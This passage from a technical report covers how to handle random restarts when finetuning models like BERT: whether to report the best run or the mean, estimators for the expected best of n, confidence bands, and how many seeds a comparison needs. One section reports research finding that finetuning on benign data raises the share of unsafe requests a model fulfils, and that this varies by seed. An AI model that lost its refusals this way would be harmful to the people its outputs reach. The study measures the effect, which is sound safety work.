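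The RTE gain hardly depends on which score is used. Phang and colleagues' two tables show gains of 13.4 and 9.4 points in the best of 20 restarts, and Zhang found a gain of 12.3 in the mean. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* reports medians over at least 20 runs for a related method, training one model on several tasks at once. Adding MNLI raised the median RTE score from 70.0 to 83.4, while adding three less closely related tasks raised it only to 75.1. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples of nearly the same task as RTE, so it gives the model information that a better optimizer can't supply.

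The evidence on CoLA is less clear. MNLI training lowered the best score by 2.3 points in Phang's experiments and raised the mean by 0.9 points in Zhang's. The two sets of experiments used different scores, optimizers and evaluation examples, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result.

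## When is the best restart the right thing to report?

The best restart's score is the right one to report when readers will use that model, or when they can run the same number of restarts and choose among them the same way. Showing that one training method is better than another requires an average score, either over single runs or over repetitions of the whole selection procedure. Even when readers will use the chosen model, its dev score may be a poor guide to its performance on inputs unlike the dev examples, where restarts can differ much more.

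### The case for the best run

Suppose a company will use a finetuned translation model for two years. A few extra restarts cost little compared with that much use, so the company finetunes five models, keeps the one with the best dev score and deletes the others. Bajgar and colleagues have this kind of user in mind when they defend an interest in the best run, since a mean over the five would mostly describe deleted models.

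Developers of large models do the same. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for turning pretrained language models into assistants. Its developers repeated the supervised finetuning stage with several seeds, even though one run of the larger model, with 70 billion weights, took 50 hours on 64 graphics processors. Scores varied noticeably between seeds. The developers tried averaging the weights of two runs, which scored 72.5 on the larger model, compared with 71.8 for the default seed. The best single run did about as well as the best average, so they kept the single run. People who download the model get this run, so its score matters more to them than the mean over seeds.

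In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that researchers should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter, and that a paper using one fixed seed underestimates what its design can do. Bethard also objects to comparing designs by their score distributions over seeds, because a comparison of the best model from each design shouldn't include the worse models that most seeds produce, and a comparison of everything the designs can produce should vary the other hyperparameters too. In a sample of 85 language-processing papers, Bethard found 24 that compared performance over seeds alone and 12 that used seeds to select a model.

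Unlike a good learning rate, however, a good seed is hard for other researchers to reuse, although they can repeat the search for one. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* compared five seeds across many language tasks and found that none was better on all of them, not even 42, which some researchers believe is lucky. Bethard points out that the same seed can give different results even on the same task, especially on graphics processors.

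The objection to varying only the seed applies when a paper compares two network designs whose hyperparameters have not been fixed. If the paper compares two complete recipes with every hyperparameter fixed, only the seed is left to vary, so the distribution over seeds is the right one.

### What a stated restart budget fixes

Bajgar and colleagues object that papers often leave out the number of runs, even though the expected best score depends on it. They add that a failed replication can't refute a reported best score, even if 100 new runs all fall well short, because the paper claims only that one run reached it.

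Stating the restart budget resolves much of this. For a given method, the best of 20 restarts has a definite average that another team can test. The invented method from earlier has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Its best of 20 averages 74.7 with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so two teams that each run 20 restarts should get best scores within about 3.7 points of each other 95% of the time. If a paper reports 74.7 and a second team's best of 20 is 70, something besides the seeds probably differs. If the paper hadn't stated its budget, the second team couldn't have told whether the first had simply run more restarts.

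A group with more computing power can still get a higher score by running more restarts, and a single best-of-20 result is noisy. Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose running more than $n$ restarts and estimating the expected best of $n$, where $n$ is the number of models a user would train. They chose five for their reading-comprehension model, because one run takes about two hours on a single graphics processor and five can finish overnight.

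The case for reporting the best run also depends on whether choosing by dev score produces a better model. With a dev–test correlation of 0.2, the best of five restarts in the invented example is only 0.6 points better than average on new examples. The translation company would keep one model and delete four, but the mean test score of all five would still describe the one it kept quite well. The company's users need the selected run's test score rather than the best dev score.

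### Restarting as part of the training method

A researcher can treat the restarts and the selection of the best one as part of the training method, and then repeat the whole method. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues did this in *Augmented SBERT* (2020) with SBERT, a version of BERT that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which makes sentences quick to compare. In their method, a slower but more accurate BERT model labels extra sentence pairs, and SBERT trains on both these and the original pairs.

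For each result, one study started five runs with different seeds, scored them on the dev set after 20% of training and finished only the best one. It repeated this procedure ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten test scores. The mean estimates the score someone following the same procedure will get, so a replication can confirm or refute it.

Thakur and colleagues also give test scores for ordinary SBERT with and without the selection step.

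| Task | One seed | Best of five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Spanish sentences | 68.4 ± 5.3 | 72.1 ± 2.1 |
| Similarity of arguments, familiar topics | 61.2 ± 1.7 | 63.8 ± 2.3 |
| Duplicate questions from Quora | 73.4 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC | 84.4 ± 0.7 | 84.4 ± 0.5 |

Selection appears to add 3.7 points on the Spanish task and nothing on MRPC. Some of the test gains may be luck, though, because the dev scores rose less than expected. Picking the best of five by dev score should raise the dev score by about 1.2 standard deviations, or slightly less when the choice is made 20% of the way through training. That would be about a point on each of the first two tasks and 0.4 on the third, but the dev scores on all three rose by less than 0.2. On the Spanish task, the difference between the two means also has a standard error of 1.8 points.

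Both methods in a comparison need the same selection step. Thakur and colleagues also trained ordinary SBERT with five seeds. On the Spanish task, the best version of their new method scored 76.2, which is 4.2 points above SBERT with selection and 7.9 above SBERT without it. Using restarts only for the new method would have made its gain look almost twice as large.

### Stopping weak restarts early

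Finishing every restart wastes computing time when some are clearly going badly. Dodge and colleagues tested a simple way to save it:

1. Start $t$ runs with different seeds.
2. After a fraction $f$ of the training, score all of them on the dev set.
3. Finish the $p$ runs with the highest scores and drop the rest.

If a full run takes $s$ updates, the total cost is

$$(tf + p(1-f))\,s.$$

The first term covers the early part of all $t$ runs, and the second covers the later part of the $p$ runs that continue. The MRPC example from the previous section takes the equivalent of $41 \times 0.3 + 11 \times 0.7 = 20$ full runs. The SBERT procedure takes the equivalent of $5 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.8$ full runs instead of five.

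The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. Dodge and colleagues found that a researcher could spot the failing CoLA runs halfway through the first of three epochs. On all three small tasks, the ranking of runs during the first epoch was close to the final one, while on SST-2 this took two epochs. Thakur and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.8 between dev scores 20% of the way through training and those at the end.

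To find good values of $t$, $f$ and $p$, Dodge and colleagues drew 50,000 random samples from their finished runs for each setting. They tried budgets of one to 30 full runs. It was usually best to start many more runs than the budget could cover in full and to finish about half as many as it could cover. On three of the four tasks, the best time to stop the weak runs was after 20% to 30% of training.

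They describe the gains as small but reasonably consistent. Large gains would be surprising, because if scores are normally distributed, choosing from 41 runs instead of 20 raises the expected best dev score by at most 0.3 standard deviations. The gain could be smaller on a new task, since they chose the settings using the same runs they used to measure the improvement.

A paper that reports the best restart should count every run the researchers started. If they started 41 runs, finished 11 and kept the best, the restart budget is 41.

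### When the mean or median is right

Some users can't train several models and keep the best. Bajgar and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median when training is extremely expensive or has to be repeated, such as when each customer needs a separate model.

The mean and median can give such users different information. Suppose a company trains one model for each of 200 customers and doesn't check them. If one run in ten fails with a score of 53 and the others score 70, the median is 70 and the mean is 68.3. The median is what a typical customer gets, but 20 customers get a useless model. Those failures lower the mean, but the mean doesn't show how many there were, so the company also needs the failure rate.

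The mean is also the natural choice for a claim about a training method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos noticed that they had drawn all their conclusions by saying that recipe B was worse because it scored lower than recipe A, which assumes that A would get the same score again. They came to see runs that differ only in their seed as the control condition, because these show how much scores change when the recipe stays the same. In their experiments, this variation was roughly twice as large as the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions, which is what error bars usually show.

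That finding also limits Bethard's suggested alternative, which is to choose the best model from each design and compare the two on many random resamples of the test set. This can show that one finished model beats another, but not that the winning design would win again with new seeds, because the two models stay the same throughout.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the mean to support a claim about its new method, GCD. The paper repeats one of its experiments with five seeds to check that GCD hadn't benefited from one lucky run. On a tool-use task with Qwen3-4B-Base, GCD averaged 69.6 ± 0.5 and ordinary supervised finetuning averaged 63.2 ± 0.6. This gap is more than ten times either standard deviation, so comparing the best of five runs would almost certainly give the same winner. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 66.9 ± 0.4 and 66.0 ± 0.4. Comparing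 one run of each method would then give the wrong winner about 6% of the time, if the means are accurate and the scores are normally distributed.

### What a high dev score leaves open

Restarts with similar dev scores can still differ on HANS, a test for reliance on superficial cues, as an earlier section showed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) finetuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, changing only the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the dev set, and two runs gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average.

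They then tested the runs on HANS, which contains examples where shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a text implies any sentence made from its words. A model that uses it will wrongly answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on the five HANS categories in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| What makes the sentence misleading | Lowest of 100 runs | Mean | Highest |
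|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Most of the 30 HANS categories varied much less, so these are extreme cases. They still matter for anyone choosing a restart by its MNLI score, because the dev scores span only 1.2 points and don't show that one run gets three quarters of the prepositional-phrase examples right while another gets almost none.

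The best run, at 76%, is enough to show that BERT *can* learn to handle many of these sentences from MNLI, but the mean of 41% is a better guide to what it will usually learn. If McCoy and colleagues had trained only one model, they could have reached very different conclusions about how well BERT handles these sentences, depending on the seed.

Jordan found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Across 1,000 runs trained on ImageNet photos, real quality had a standard deviation of 0.03 points on ordinary validation images but 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. In the SBERT experiments, the Spanish training and dev sentences came from news articles and Wikipedia, while the test sentences were image captions. The standard deviation over single seeds was 1.0 on the dev set and 5.3 on the test set.

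Choosing among restarts may therefore be more worthwhile when the model will face unfamiliar inputs, provided the researcher has labelled examples of those inputs to choose with. An ordinary dev set may not help much. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) suggests instead trying at least 30 seeds and picking a model that has high validation accuracy and also behaves much like a typical run. That could rule out unusual models, but it wouldn't have helped with the swapped sentences in HANS, where the typical run does badly.

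### When the worst run matters most

Finetuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They finetuned two small open models on two general datasets of instructions and answers, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. After each of five epochs, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share each model fulfilled, which they call the harmfulness score.

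Finetuning raised the score in every case. Scores varied most across seeds for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on the Dolly dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. The most harmful of the five models fulfilled about 40 more requests than the least harmful.

The seed may not account for all of that difference. The models' outputs were partly random in this test, and Fraser and colleagues found that a single finetuned model got different scores when they tested it repeatedly. If every request had the same 77.5% chance of success, five scores would differ by chance, with an average range of about 4.6 points. The actual range was 9 points, but it was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it is a poor estimate of how much seeds usually matter. It is still a good reason to test several runs.

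A developer who finetunes a model five times and releases only the least harmful version can fairly report that version's score, preferably on requests that weren't used to choose it. But reporting only that score would be misleading if the developer published the recipe or claimed that it makes finetuning safer, because other people who use the recipe may not get the same result. Fraser and colleagues recommend doing several runs before claiming that one model or safeguard is safer than another.

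Many people may use a published recipe, each training only once and never testing for safety. The most harmful of their models could then matter more than the average one. That model has the highest harmfulness score, so the formula for the expected best of $n$ also gives its expected score. If the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the most harmful of 100 models will score about 0.85 on average.

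## How is the expected best of n restarts estimated?

Researchers estimate the expected best of n by taking the best score in every set of n runs they could draw from their finished restarts and averaging those scores. A paper with 50 restarts and a paper with 10 can then both report an expected best of five, which makes their results comparable. The calculation has three versions, which give nearly the same result when n is well below the number of finished runs.

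The calculation requires the score of every run, not just the best one. Dodge and colleagues published the dev scores of all 2,100 of their BERT runs, so anyone can work out what their best RTE score would have been, on average, with 20 restarts instead of 625. It would be fairer to compare that average, rather than 77.3, with the best of 20 that Phang and colleagues reported.

### Three ways to draw the runs

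Suppose five restarts score 52, 68, 69, 70 and 72, and a reader wants the expected best of two. The answer should lie between the mean, 66.2, and the highest score, 72.

One way is to list all the pairs of different runs. There are ten. The run with 72 is the best in four of them, 70 in three, 69 in two and 68 in one, so the average is

$$\frac{1 \times 68 + 2 \times 69 + 3 \times 70 + 4 \times 72}{10} = 70.4.$$

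The same counting works for any number of finished runs $B$, with scores sorted from the lowest, $x_1$, to the highest, $x_B$. The score $x_i$ is the best in a set when the other $n-1$ runs all come from the $i-1$ runs below it. The estimate is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, x_i,$$

where $\binom{B}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ runs from $B$. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed this version, which draws runs without replacement, in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*.

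They were responding to Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Show Your Work* had introduced a version that draws runs with replacement, so the same run can appear in a set more than once. It starts from the rule that the best of $n$ restarts scores $x$ or less with probability $F(x)^n$. Nobody knows $F$ exactly, so Dodge and colleagues replaced it with the share of finished runs that scored $x$ or less. For $x_i$ that share is $i/B$, which gives

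$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} \left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right] x_i.$$

In the example, the weights are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 twenty-fifths, and the estimate is 69.6.

The remaining version comes from Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. It also allows repeats but ignores the order of the draws, so it counts each possible collection once. Mathematicians call such a collection a multiset. Five runs make 15 multisets of two: the ten pairs of different runs, and five in which a run is paired with itself. The general formula is

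$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{\binom{i+n-2}{n-1}}{\binom{B+n-1}{n}}\, x_i,$$

and the estimate for the example is 69.0.

The three answers differ only in how often a run is paired with itself. Pairs of different runs have an average best score of 70.4. A run paired with itself gives its own score, and these self-pairs average 66.2. Drawing without replacement produces no self-pairs, while they make up a fifth of the draws with replacement and a third of the multisets.

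| n | Without replacement | With replacement | Multisets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 70.8 |

When $n$ equals $B$, there is only one set to draw without replacement, so that estimate is simply the best score.

Code for the 2019 version should calculate the shares from all $B$ runs. Tang and colleagues point out that the formula printed in *Show Your Work* uses only the first $n$, apparently a notation error, since the published code uses all of them.

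The formula without replacement is also common in work on language models that give several answers to one question. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) use it in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* to train a model for the best of its answers instead of the average one. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to simplify mathematical proofs, also uses it to estimate the expected worst of n, by reversing the sign of every score, applying the formula and reversing the sign of the result. For the five restarts above, the expected worst of two is 62.0.

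If each result is simply a success or a failure, and $c$ of the $B$ results are successes, the formula becomes

$$1 - \frac{\binom{B-c}{n}}{\binom{B}{n}}.$$

This is the estimated chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds, and it also applies to restarts. In the mixout experiments, 7 of 20 default runs failed on CoLA, so the estimated chance that at least one of three such restarts succeeds is about 97%.

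### Which estimate is better?

Tang and colleagues proved that drawing with replacement gives an estimate that is too low on average, while drawing without replacement gives one that is right on average (in statistical terms, unbiased). Their proof compares how much weight each formula gives to the lowest $k$ scores. The totals are

$$\frac{\binom{k}{n}}{\binom{B}{n}} \text{ without replacement and } \left(\frac{k}{B}\right)^n \text{ with replacement.}$$

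For $n$ above 1 and $k$ below $B$, sampling with replacement gives the $k$ lowest scores more total weight than sampling without replacement, so they pull its estimate down more. Dodge and colleagues proved in 2021 that multisets give low scores even more weight.

The bias shrinks as the number of finished runs grows. The table shows how far each estimate of the expected best of five falls below the true value, on average, if scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

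| Finished restarts | With replacement | Multisets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This matters when papers use different numbers of restarts. If one team runs a method five times, another runs the same method 50 times, and both estimate the best of five by drawing with replacement, the second team's estimate will be about 0.6 points higher on average. Drawing without replacement avoids this difference.

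The bias also grows with the spread of the scores, so it can favour a steadier method over a more variable one. Tang and colleagues found this with two networks that sort news articles by topic, an MLP (a simple kind of network) and an LSTM (which reads a text word by word). They fitted smooth curves to the scores from about 150 training runs of each, with varied hyperparameters, and drew simulated scores from these curves, so they knew the true expected best for every n. The LSTM's scores varied far more than the MLP's. For n between 20 and 25, the LSTM had the higher true expected best, but estimates made with replacement from 25 runs were on average higher for the MLP. Averaging over more experiments of 25 runs each would not have corrected this.

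Tang and colleagues also counted how often the estimate with replacement fell below the true value, and found that the proportion rose quickly with n. An unbiased estimate is correct on average but can still be too low more often than too high, so their expectation that it would be too low exactly half the time isn't quite right. For example, when n equals B and scores are normal, the unbiased estimate is too low slightly more than half the time.

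In their 2021 reply, Dodge and colleagues accepted the bias but argued that variance matters as well. An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any one experiment. The usual way to combine the two problems is the mean squared error,

$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

which is the average squared distance from the true value.

They drew 10,000 samples of 30 scores from a simulated distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 7, and calculated all three estimates for every n up to 30. The unbiased estimate had the highest variance. The estimate based on multisets had the lowest variance but the largest bias, and the one based on drawing with replacement had the lowest mean squared error.

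By a rough calculation, 30 draws with replacement from 30 runs include about 19 different runs on average, which makes the estimate about 1.4 points too low. If every multiset of 30 runs is equally likely, the average falls to about 15 different runs and the estimate is about 2.1 points too low. But the best of 30 scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a biased method can still be more accurate overall if it reduces this noise enough.

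Dodge and colleagues then tested how often each estimate leads to the wrong choice of model. They trained a CNN (a kind of neural network) and a simpler linear model 100 times each, with random hyperparameters, to rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-step scale. All three estimates ranked the CNN higher at every n when calculated from all 100 runs, so the researchers treated it as the better model. They then drew 50,000 smaller samples at each size from 15 to 30 runs and counted how often each estimate ranked the linear model higher. This happened more often with the unbiased estimate than with the other two, and Dodge and colleagues recommended drawing with replacement.

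This evidence is limited because the experiment compared the models only at n equal to B, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score in the sample. The experiment shows that comparing two best scores is less reliable than comparing weighted averages of several high scores, but it doesn't show which formula is better for estimating the best of five from 30 runs, where all three would give similar answers.

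The published numbers also conflict. An appendix gives the highest accuracy in 100 runs as 41.3 for the CNN and 42.7 for the linear model. If those are correct, the unbiased estimate at n = 100 must favour the linear model, but the paper says it favours the CNN. Perhaps the two figures are swapped. Otherwise, the CNN's lead doesn't hold at the largest budgets.

The choice of formula often matters less than which runs are in the sample. Lourie, Cho and He (2023) showed this in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, using Tang's data on the MLP and the LSTM. In one sample of 25 runs of each, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 runs by the estimate with replacement and after 13 runs by the unbiased estimate. In another sample of 25, the LSTM never overtook the MLP by either estimate.

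The best solution is to finish many more than n restarts. If that is impossible, drawing without replacement is safer for comparing papers with different budgets, or methods whose scores have very different spreads. Drawing with replacement can give a smaller error for a single method when n is close to B.

### Estimating the test score of the selected run

All three formulas, as described so far, use dev scores both to choose the best run and to report its score. "Unbiased" therefore means only that the estimate of the best *dev* score is right on average, and that score still overestimates performance on new examples.

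Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by sorting the runs by dev score and averaging their test scores. If $t_i$ is the test score of the run with the $i$-th lowest dev score, their estimate is

$$\text{Boo}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right] t_i.$$

The name is short for "best out of n". *Show Your Work*, which appeared a year later, uses the same weights. Runs with tied dev scores share their combined weight equally, which is useful on a small dev set such as RTE's.

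The table applies both calculations to the six invented BERT restarts from the start of the report, whose dev scores ranged from 52.7 to 71.8.

| n | Expected best dev score | Expected test score of the selected run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| 5 | 71.3 | 69.3 |

A second restart raises both scores by about 2.5 to 3 points, mainly because the failed run is rarely the better of two. Going from two restarts to five raises the dev score by 1.3 points but the test score by only 0.6.

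Zhang and colleagues did nearly the same calculation by simulating different numbers of BERT restarts. Bajgar's formula gives the exact value that such a simulation approaches, so it avoids the extra error from a limited number of random draws.

Bajgar and colleagues also give a version for normally distributed scores, which puts the measured mean, standard deviation and dev–test correlation into the formula for a known distribution. In their tests it was somewhat less noisy than the weighted average, but it can be biased if the scores aren't normal, so failed runs would be one reason to avoid it.

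Bajgar and colleagues advise researchers to set n to the number of models a user would train. They recognize that this leaves researchers free to pick whichever value makes their method look best, but they expect the papers on each task to settle on a common value. Because readers also have different budgets, they would ideally like researchers to publish all their scores, so that each reader could calculate the result for any n up to a limit.

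### Reading an expected-performance curve

In 2019, Dodge and colleagues recommended plotting the estimate for every n from 1 to B. The curve starts at the mean when n = 1 and rises as n grows. If it rises steeply at first, a second or third restart helps a lot, often because some runs fail.

The curve of expected best score against n can't go above the highest score among the B finished runs, so it flattens as n approaches B, even if more restarts would have produced better scores. A flat right-hand end therefore doesn't show that the method has reached its limit.

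When the curves of two methods cross, the better choice depends on the budget. For the invented methods A and B in an earlier section, the curves cross between one restart and two. In a real example, Dodge and colleagues trained logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a CNN 50 times each on film reviews, varying hyperparameters as well as seeds. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten runs, and the CNN was ahead after that. A paper that reported only the best of 50 would have given 39.8 for logistic regression and 40.5 for the CNN, and readers could not have seen that logistic regression was better for small budgets.

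A curve also shows roughly how many runs it takes to reach a given score. The CNN needed about 16 runs to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5.

If one method takes longer to train, the horizontal axis should show computing time instead of runs. In the same experiment, a CNN run took 39 seconds and a logistic-regression run took less than two, so the curves would cross much later if plotted against time.

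Dodge and colleagues plotted results against time to revisit whether to finetune ELMo, an early pretrained language model, or keep its weights fixed and train only the network that uses its output. An earlier study had favoured fixed weights. Dodge and colleagues found that fixed weights were better for budgets between about six hours and a day, but finetuning was better with ten days. With less than two hours, it was best to use simpler word vectors instead of ELMo.

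They also used the curves to estimate how much tuning went into published results. On the SciTail science questions, the simplest baseline needed only two runs to match its published accuracy, while the paper's proposed model needed 20. This suggests that the proposed model may have had more tuning, but doesn't prove it, because researchers who adjust settings by hand may reach a good score in fewer runs than a random search needs.

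### How uncertain is the curve?

Bootstrap error bars, which come from recalculating an estimate on many random resamples of the data, are common but work badly for expected-performance curves. In Tang's simulations with 50 finished runs, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at n = 20. A resample cannot include a score higher than the highest one observed, so the bootstrap misses much of the uncertainty about the top of the distribution.

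Lourie and colleagues developed confidence bands that work. Their method relies on $F(x_i)$, the share of all possible restarts that score no higher than $x_i$, following a known distribution that depends only on $i$ and $B$. This gives upper and lower limits for $F$ at every score. Raising these limits to the power $n$ gives limits for the distribution of the best of $n$, and hence for its median. Lourie and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because it is easy to interpret (half of all sets of $n$ restarts have a higher best score) and because its bands are narrower.

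The bands show that a sample gives little information about large n. With 48 finished runs, there is a 10% chance that at least 4.7% of all possible restarts would beat the best score so far. If so, the best of 15 new restarts would beat it more than half the time, and there is no way to tell from the data by how much. At 80% confidence for the whole curve, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 times as many runs as the largest n for which they wanted an upper limit. For a best of five, that is about 31 restarts.

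The guarantee is exact only for continuous scores. Accuracy on a small dev set can take only a limited number of values, and for scores like this Lourie and colleagues offer wider, conservative bands.

### Independent runs and larger budgets

All these methods assume that the runs are independent. This is true of restarts with fresh seeds and runs with randomly chosen hyperparameters, but not of runs where a researcher or a program picks each setting after seeing earlier results. If weak restarts are stopped early, using only the scores of the runs that finish would make the estimate too high.

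The BERT curves of Dodge and colleagues don't fully meet the condition either, because many of their 625 runs per small task share a seed for the starting weights or the data order. The effect is probably small for low n, since fixing either seed barely narrowed the spread of scores. It could matter more near n = 625, because 625 fresh restarts would include many more starting weights and data orders.

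None of the three formulas can estimate the best of more than $B$ restarts. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate exists when $n$ is larger than $B$, even if each run can only succeed or fail. If a run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$, which contains $p^n$. The average of any estimate based on $B$ runs contains no power of $p$ above $p^B$, so it can't equal $1-(1-p)^n$ for every $p$.

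To go further, a researcher has to assume a shape for the score distribution. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) does this for random hyperparameter search, fitting a four-parameter curve to the better scores from 48 runs in three settings, including finetuning a BERT-like model. The resulting bands extended beyond 48 runs, while bands computed without an assumed shape had no upper limit beyond eight runs.

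For restarts with fixed hyperparameters, a normal distribution may describe the scores well enough to estimate the expected best. Lourie and colleagues retrained an image classifier 128 times with each of eight settings, and the scores were close to normal for all but the worst setting. But they trained this model from scratch, and finetuning can produce failed runs that a normal distribution doesn't describe.

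Even when scores are normally distributed, a few restarts give a poor estimate of the expected best of many. With ten restarts, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. For a method with a true standard deviation of 2.5 points, that error alone shifts the estimated best of 100 by about 1.5 points.

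## How many restarts does a comparison need, and what should the paper state?

The number of restarts needed depends on how big the difference between methods is and how much scores vary between restarts. Detecting a 2-point difference on RTE takes about 29 restarts of each method, while detecting a 1-point difference on a task with less variation takes about 11. Three to five restarts can detect only large differences. The paper should state how many restarts it used, count the failed runs and publish the score of every run.

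### The sample-size calculation

Suppose two methods get $n$ restarts each, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two means then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the two methods are equally good, the difference will still be significant 5% of the time.

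Researchers also want a good chance of finding a difference that does exist. Statisticians call this chance the power of a test, and the usual target is 80%. In 80% of experiments, the measured difference falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference $\Delta$. To clear the threshold of 1.96 that often, $\Delta$ must be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. This gives

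$$\Delta = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 2 \times 2.80^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With the recipe of Mosbach and colleagues, BERT-large's RTE scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Detecting a 2-point difference between methods on RTE takes $15.7 \times 2.7^2/2^2 = 28.6$, which rounds up to 29 restarts of each method. On MRPC, the same model and recipe gave a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so detecting a 1-point difference takes $15.7 \times 0.8^2 = 10.05$, which rounds up to 11. These counts are for a known standard deviation. If the test has to estimate it from the runs, each method needs about one more restart.

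Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of restarts you need. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning after pretraining, which trains a language model by rewarding good answers. The standard deviation between seeds was about 5 points, so detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points takes 16, 44 and 99 seeds per method.

The number of restarts needed also varies enormously between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports the variance of accuracy over five seeds, which can be used in the formula. To detect a 1-point difference, each method would need 287 restarts on RTE, where the variance was 18.22, and about 200 on COPA and MultiRC. On QNLI and QQP, which have far more training data, three or four would be enough. These figures are rough because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off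 by about a third, and the number of restarts depends on its square. A researcher who plans an experiment from a five-run pilot could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Failed runs greatly increase the number of restarts needed to compare means. In the earlier example, where 48% of RTE runs failed, the standard deviation was 8.5 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 284 restarts of each method. Fixing the optimizer first takes much less compute. If the two methods have different standard deviations, $7.85\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$ replaces $15.7\,\sigma^2$, so one unstable method is enough to increase the number of restarts needed for both.

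Researchers who already have some scores can use the *deep-significance* software (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022) instead of the formula. It adds a constant to every score to imitate a better method, then resamples the original and shifted scores many times and counts how often a test detects the difference.

### What three to five restarts can show

The table reverses the calculation, giving the smallest true difference that a t-test will detect 80% of the time. The values account for the need to estimate the standard deviation.

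| Restarts of each method | In standard deviations | RTE, deviation 2.7 | MRPC, deviation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 8.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Three restarts would be enough to confirm the gain of about 12 points from training on MNLI before RTE, but not most of the other gains in the BERT papers. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) is slightly more cautious and recommends about 100 seeds for a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 for two.

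Small experiments often miss real gains and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. Suppose one method is truly 2 points better than another on RTE, and a researcher runs five restarts of each. The test will detect the difference only about 18% of the time. When it does, the measured difference will usually be around 4 points or more, because anything much smaller doesn't reach significance. A journal that published only significant results would therefore report the gain at about twice its real size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* warns of both effects in language-processing research.

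With five seeds, chance can also produce a convincing difference between identical algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two groups of five runs of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm on a simulated running robot, using different seeds. A t-test gave $p = 0.031$, and a bootstrap interval also excluded zero. A 5% test allows one false alarm in 20 such comparisons, so this result isn't a fault in the test.

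In a more extreme case, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test between the groups, averaged over the whole of training, gave $p = 0.0016$. A random split should give a value that low only about once in 600 tries, so either this split was unusual or the scores didn't meet the test's assumptions. According to Colas and colleagues, every paper reviewed in the 2017 paper had used five seeds or fewer.

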